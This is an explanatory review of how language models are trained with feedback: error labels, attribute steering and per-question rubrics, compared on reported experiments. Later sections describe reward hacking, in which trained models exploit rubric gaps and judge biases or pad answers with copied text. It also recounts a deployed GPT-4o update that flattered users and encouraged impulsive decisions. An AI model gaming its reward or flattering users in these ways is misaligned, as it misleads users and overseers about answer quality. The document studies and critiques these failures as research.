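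Completeness judgments were easier for a reward model to learn than preferences. The completeness model identified the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the preference model identified the preferred answer 57.2% of the time. This higher accuracy doesn't show that completeness is a better training target, because a quality can be easy to predict and still matter little to readers.

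The researchers then trained the language model with each kind of feedback. The table shows how their three error-detecting reward models scored the results.

| Model | Sentence parts with no relevance error | Sentences with no factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| Trained on preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
| Trained on error labels | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |

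These scores favour the model trained on error labels because the same reward models guided its training. However, the pattern was the same when workers marked errors in answers to 200 test questions. Training on preferences reduced factual errors but increased irrelevant and repetitive text. The model trained on error labels did better on both. Workers also judged its answers more complete than the preference-trained model's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied.

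The difference nearly disappeared when workers chose the better answer overall. They preferred the model trained on error labels in 61 cases (30.5%) and the model trained on preferences in 49 (24.5%). If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about three times in ten. Training on error labels clearly reduced those errors, but it is much less certain that it produced answers people liked better.

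### Is it the criteria or the location?

This study kept the workers, the questions and the starting model the same, which few later studies do. But unlike the preferences, the error labels both separated the criteria and showed where in an answer each error was. The model received rewards for facts and relevance after every sentence or part of a sentence, whereas the preference reward came only at the end of the answer.

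A second experiment by Wu and colleagues isolates the effect of location. They trained GPT-2, an older language model, to write less toxic text, using an automatic classifier that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. One version received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence:

reward = (toxicity of the text before the sentence) − (toxicity of the text including the sentence).

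Adding up these rewards cancels every term except the first and last, so the total differs from the single reward only by a constant. The two versions therefore differed mainly in when the reward arrived. The most toxic of four samples had an average toxicity of 0.192 before training, 0.130 with a single reward and 0.081 with a reward after each sentence.

The location of the feedback can evidently matter a lot by itself, so some of the advantage of error labels in the first experiment may come from pointing to the faulty sentence, which a rubric that scores the whole answer would not do. The toxicity result is weaker because the same classifier supplied the reward and measured the improvement. The researchers also tuned each version separately, and the single-reward version ended up with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model.

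### Changing the weights

Separate reward models let a developer choose how much each criterion counts. Wu and colleagues kept the weights for facts (0.5) and completeness (0.3) fixed and trained three models with different weights for relevance.

| Weight for relevance | Sentence parts with no relevance error | Sentences with no factual error | Completeness score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
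| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 24% shorter |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | Baseline |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 11% longer |

A lower weight for relevance made answers longer, more complete and more accurate. The reward calculation helps explain why. Suppose the model copies a true but irrelevant two-part sentence from a passage. The sentence earns 0.5 for being true and loses the relevance weight once for each part. Its net reward is −0.3 with a weight of 0.4, −0.1 with 0.3, and +0.1 with 0.2. Copying it therefore increases the reward at the lowest weight, even without any credit for completeness.

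This also explains why accuracy improved. Text copied from a passage is usually correct, so padding an answer with it raises the share of correct sentences without making the direct answer any more reliable. It's impossible to tell from the automatic scores whether the direct answer improved or was only padded. The researchers also read answers to 30 questions themselves. For 24 of them, the answers followed the expected pattern, with the shortest ones more relevant but less factual and complete.

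Removing one reward model had a larger effect. Without the relevance model, answers became 76% longer and included a lot of text copied from the passages. Without the factual model, answers became shorter and often contained made-up information. The share of sentences with no detected factual error fell to 64.0%, below the 73.5% measured before reinforcement learning. Leaving a criterion out of the reward can make the model worse on that criterion than it was before reinforcement learning, because the other rewards favor answers that do worse on it.

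### Requesting a level of each attribute

Wu and colleagues had to train a new model for each set of weights. NVIDIA used a method called SteerLM to train a single model whose style developers can change whenever they use it. *HelpSteer* describes the steps:

1. A reward model learns from annotators' scores to predict attributes such as correctness and verbosity.
2. It scores the answers in an existing collection of conversations, here Open Assistant.
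3. The language model learns to reproduce each answer from the prompt and its attribute scores.
4. At use, the developer adds the desired scores to the prompt, such as 4 for correctness and 1 for verbosity.

The model learns to imitate good and bad answers alike, with the scores telling it which kind to write. No reinforcement learning is involved.

The table gives results for versions of Llama 2 70B on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. GPT-4 marks each answer from 1 to 10.

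| Training method | Human judgements used | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 6.29 |
| SteerLM | Open Assistant ratings | 6.90 |
| DPO | Open Assistant preferences | 6.98 |
| RLHF | Anthropic's 2022 comparisons | 7.21 |
| SteerLM | *HelpSteer* scores | 7.36 |
| SteerLM | *HelpSteer* scores and Open Assistant ratings | 7.54 |

The SteerLM and RLHF models differed in prompts, annotators and training method, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the type of feedback. Comparing the imitation model with the three SteerLM models gives better evidence about the labels, because all four learned from the same Open Assistant answers. Adding attribute scores to those answers raised the result from 6.29 to as much as 7.54.

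The two models that relied only on Open Assistant's judgements scored almost the same, 6.90 with ratings and 6.98 with preferences. The form of the feedback seems to have mattered less than the quality of the labels or the choice of attributes. The *HelpSteer* ratings covered correctness and coherence, while the Open Assistant ratings covered quality, humour, creativity and toxicity.

The researchers also removed one attribute at a time. Each removal lowered the MT Bench score by 0.37 to 0.62 points. They concluded that the model uses each attribute for its intended purpose, but the truthfulness results do not fit that conclusion well. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the full model scored 56.1%. Removing correctness lowered the score to 54.7%, but removing verbosity lowered it more, to 52.2%, and removing helpfulness raised it to 57.5%. Either the attributes overlap in what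 they teach, or differences of this size are partly noise.

People compared only three of the models. Twelve volunteers ranked answers to the 80 opening questions, with three volunteers for each question. They preferred SteerLM's answer to the RLHF model's 62.9% of the time, and to that of Meta's Llama 2 chat model 57.5% of the time. SteerLM's answers on MT Bench were 43% longer than the RLHF model's, which may have helped it in that comparison. But Llama 2's answers were longer than SteerLM's, so length can't explain both results.

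Requesting different levels of an attribute changed the answers. Average length rose from 422 to 1,125 characters as the requested verbosity increased. Complexity was harder to control. Raising the requested level moved a standard measure of reading difficulty only from 8.5 to 9.1, or about half a year of American schooling. The change was still visible in individual answers. At a low setting, the model described gravity as a force that pulls things together, and at a high setting it described curved spacetime. With a fixed reward for complexity, the developer would have had to choose one answer for both a child and a physicist.

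### Rubrics as the reward

Five general attributes don't specify which dose a model should recommend, so Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a separate rubric for each prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions with reference answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini turned each reference answer into a rubric with an average of 7.5 criteria, each classed as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

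During training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them against the rubric in one of two ways. For a weighted sum, it checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the share of the total weight that the answer earned. For a single mark, it read the whole rubric and rated the answer from 1 to 10.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (weight 1.0 each), three important ones (0.7 each), one optional one (0.3) and one pitfall (0.9), for a total of 5.3. An answer that applies the formula, uses the patient's data correctly and then recommends the full 780 units meets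 at least one essential and one important criterion, so its reward is at least 1.7 / 5.3, or 0.32, although following it could harm the patient. A judge that gives a single overall mark can instead base it on the dose alone.

Models trained with the single mark did best overall, perhaps partly for this reason. Compared with models trained using a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, they had relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than a separate rubric for each question because it missed what each question required.

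GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench answers, so a model that had learned to exploit its grading mistakes would have scored well on both. GPQA is multiple-choice, which leaves much less room for this, so the gain on GPQA, though smaller, is stronger evidence that the models learned more than how to get high grades from GPT-4o-mini.

Nobody in the study compared the trained models' answers by reading them. Gunjal and colleagues report that rubrics improved the judges' agreement with human preferences. They took answers that medical practitioners had approved, made altered versions, and measured how often a judge scored the approved one higher. Rubrics helped judges of every size, especially small ones. This is a narrow measure of reward accuracy because it tests whether a judge notices deliberate changes, not whether it can predict which of two ordinary answers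 people would choose.

Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards* also includes no model trained on human preferences. Its summary for a wider audience presents the method as a way to correct flaws in RLHF, including reliance on subjective preferences and opaque rewards. The experiment can't show that rubrics are better in these respects, because all its reinforcement-learning baselines used a language model's overall rating.

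### Do physicians' own criteria work better?

HealthBench has rubrics written by physicians, so Gunjal and colleagues could compare them with generated ones. They trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on another 1,000.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall mark, without a reference answer | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
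| Generated rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Generated rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did 1.1 points worse than the rubrics generated from reference answers. That difference is too small to show that the generated rubrics are better, because what appears to be the same configuration scored 35.9% in one experiment and 37.2% in another. Still, one might have expected the physicians' rubrics to win, because the test scores answers on the same kind of criteria.

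Experts are still needed. Generated rubrics scored about four points lower without reference answers, so much of their value came from information in those answers. An expert who writes or approves a good answer may therefore contribute about as much as one who writes a rubric. If good answers already exist, generating rubrics from them could save a lot of expert time.

The comparison between reference answers with and without a rubric is one of the better controlled in this field. The questions, starting model and judge were the same, and the judge could draw on the reference answer in both cases. The rubric added 4.2 points, but it may also have brought in knowledge from o3-mini, the stronger model that wrote it. Gunjal and colleagues also write that even their weakest rubric method clearly surpassed the overall score with a reference answer, but the difference was 0.3 points.

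Some details of the rubrics mattered little. Removing the pitfalls left the score unchanged at 37.2%, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the generated pitfalls helped little because a language model is bad at predicting which mistakes another model will make. A physician who has often seen trainees make the same dangerous mistake might write better pitfalls, but the experiment tested only generated ones.

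### When the rubric score rises and the answers get worse

A test graded by rubric can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which three strong models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compared a model trained on medical rubrics with the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

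If both figures cover the same prompts, the preference must have reversed on at least 64% of them (85.8 + 78.4 − 100). This is a large effect, and the design isolates it fairly well because the answers stayed the same and only the judges' instructions changed. The design can't show which verdict is right. Language models have their own biases when they judge without a rubric, and physicians might side with the original model more often or less often than they do.

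Training on a rubric can also go wrong when the judge gives an answer credit for criteria it doesn't meet. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks this with two judges, the one that supplies the training reward and a stronger one from a different model family. Every 20 training steps, both grade the model's answers to unfamiliar kinds of prompt. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and the training judge marks eight as met but the stronger judge marks only six, the gap between their scores is 0.2. A gap that widens during training suggests that the model is learning to score higher with the training judge without improving its answers as much.

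This measure misses the failure in the medical experiment. A stronger judge applying the same rubric will detect a criterion wrongly marked as met, but not one missing from the rubric. The paper's remedy has the same limit. As *RubricArmor* (2026) describes it, the remedy leaves out a random subset of criteria at each training step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. This may make a particular wording harder to exploit, but the model still trains only on criteria from the original list. *RubricArmor* instead tries to repair the rubric before training, and Rezaei and colleagues' method of adding criteria during training could also fill gaps.

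Researchers often can't tell which bias a model has exploited, because a real judge has several at once. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately give a judge a known bias. They can then see when the rewarded score starts to diverge from the intended one, and compare how easily a model discovers each bias and how much it gains from it. This method isolates the cause well, but a deliberate bias may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

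The way a developer combines the criteria can also encourage reward hacking. To isolate this effect, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* keeps the criteria and the training algorithm fixed and changes only which criteria must be met together. A developer who changes the criteria and how they are combined at the same time can't tell which change helped.

### When users' approval becomes part of the reward

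Overall judgements can go wrong in a similar way. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice is called sycophancy.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025) that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

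An invented example shows how this can happen without any change to the main reward. Suppose the main reward favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 1 point, user feedback favours the flattering one by 1.5 points, and the developer combines them as

total = (1 − w) × main reward + w × user feedback.

The flattering answer scores higher when 1.5w exceeds 1 − w, which means when w is greater than 0.4. Below that weight, the user feedback might help by discouraging answers that fail in obvious ways. Above it, training favours flattery, although the main reward favours honesty as much as before.

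The thumbs are overall ratings, but they differ from those in most feedback data sets because the user who asked the question gives them, usually without seeing another answer, and most answers get no rating. A user who has just described a plan to leave their job also has a personal stake in whether the model approves, and so has more reason to reward approval than a paid annotator who reads the same conversation. Annotators' preferences can still contain a milder form of this bias. Sodhi and colleagues found that their Population A favoured answers that affirm the user's view.

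OpenAI released the new model after it did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results, and none of the tests it used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy. The user trial had much the same weakness as the reward, because people who enjoy flattery tend to rate a flattering model highly. Their ratings are therefore a poor way to detect sycophancy. A criterion such as "points out serious risks in the user's plan" would have been a more independent check.

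The case is good evidence that sycophancy can become worse in a widely used product, because millions of people encountered it. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, because the update also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not publish results for the same update without the user-feedback reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy that reward caused.

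### Rubrics that favour experts' writing

Overall judgements by language models can also reward the wrong kind of writing. In September 2026, researchers at Meta removed a section, such as the introduction, from published computer-science papers and had a language model write a replacement. Other models then compared the two versions. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news report on the work, the judges preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. The replacements had to stay within about 15% of the original's word count, so length was not the main reason for the preference.

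Rubrics made the problem worse at first. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each section, the AI-written version scored higher every time. The rubrics gave higher scores for breadth and fluent prose, and lower scores when authors had left out details on purpose. An introduction that covers every result may satisfy more criteria than one that explains why the research problem matters.

Meta's remedy uses the experts' text as the standard. The researchers revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the original sections scored higher than the replacements. In a preliminary test on sections from 13 papers, the human text's average lead on the held-out papers rose from −4.2 to 2.76 over seven rounds. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B to write sections that score well on the new rubrics, looked for weaknesses in the improved model's writing, and repeated the process.

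Using authorship as a preference label assumes that a published expert's text is better than a model's. A rubric learned from these labels could reward signs of human authorship instead of good writing. For example, a criterion about uneven sentence lengths might separate expert text from model text just as well as one about choosing the right details, but rewarding it would only make the model's prose look more human. Human readers are needed to check whether the model has learned to write better or only to imitate these signs.

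The table gives the main results. A score of 10 stands for the human-written text.

| Task | Rubric score before training | Rubric score after training | Best other model | Blind readers' choices, trained against untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | Not reported | 9.6 | Not reported | 16 to 2 |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 19 to 1 |
| Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 7.9 | None reported |

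Human readers made 38 judgements, 18 of them on papers. The researchers made those 18 by comparing two AI-written versions of sections from their own papers, without knowing which model had written which. They knew well what each section needed to do, but they had designed the training method and may have favoured the qualities their rubrics were written to measure. Judgements from readers outside the project would be a better test.

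If each judgement was independent, the readers' choices are too one-sided to be due to chance. They show that the trained model wrote better than the untrained one, which often turned introductions into summaries of the whole paper. None of the reported judgements compared the trained model's writing with an expert's, so they don't show that it writes as well as an expert. The score of 9.6 doesn't show this either, because it comes from the same kind of rubric that guided the training. The 38 judgements also fall well short of supporting the claim by Jason Weston, one of the researchers, that the team had solved the problem of "AI slop", a common name for fluent but empty AI writing.

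The reported comparisons do not isolate the effect of aligning the rubrics with experts. The untrained model had received no training on these tasks, so training on ordinary rubrics might have produced some of the same improvement. To find out, Meta could train two copies of the model on the same papers, one with the first rubrics and one with the revised ones, and have outside academics compare the results without knowing which was which.

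*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., late October 2026), a report from Meta, takes the method further and presents rubrics aligned with experts as a way to make AI research agents communicate better with the people they work with. Training raised the score for Wikipedia articles by only 1.3 points and left the model far behind GPT-5.6, which suggests that success may depend on the kind of writing. Meta attributes the weak result partly to the limits of the Qwen model that judged the articles during training.
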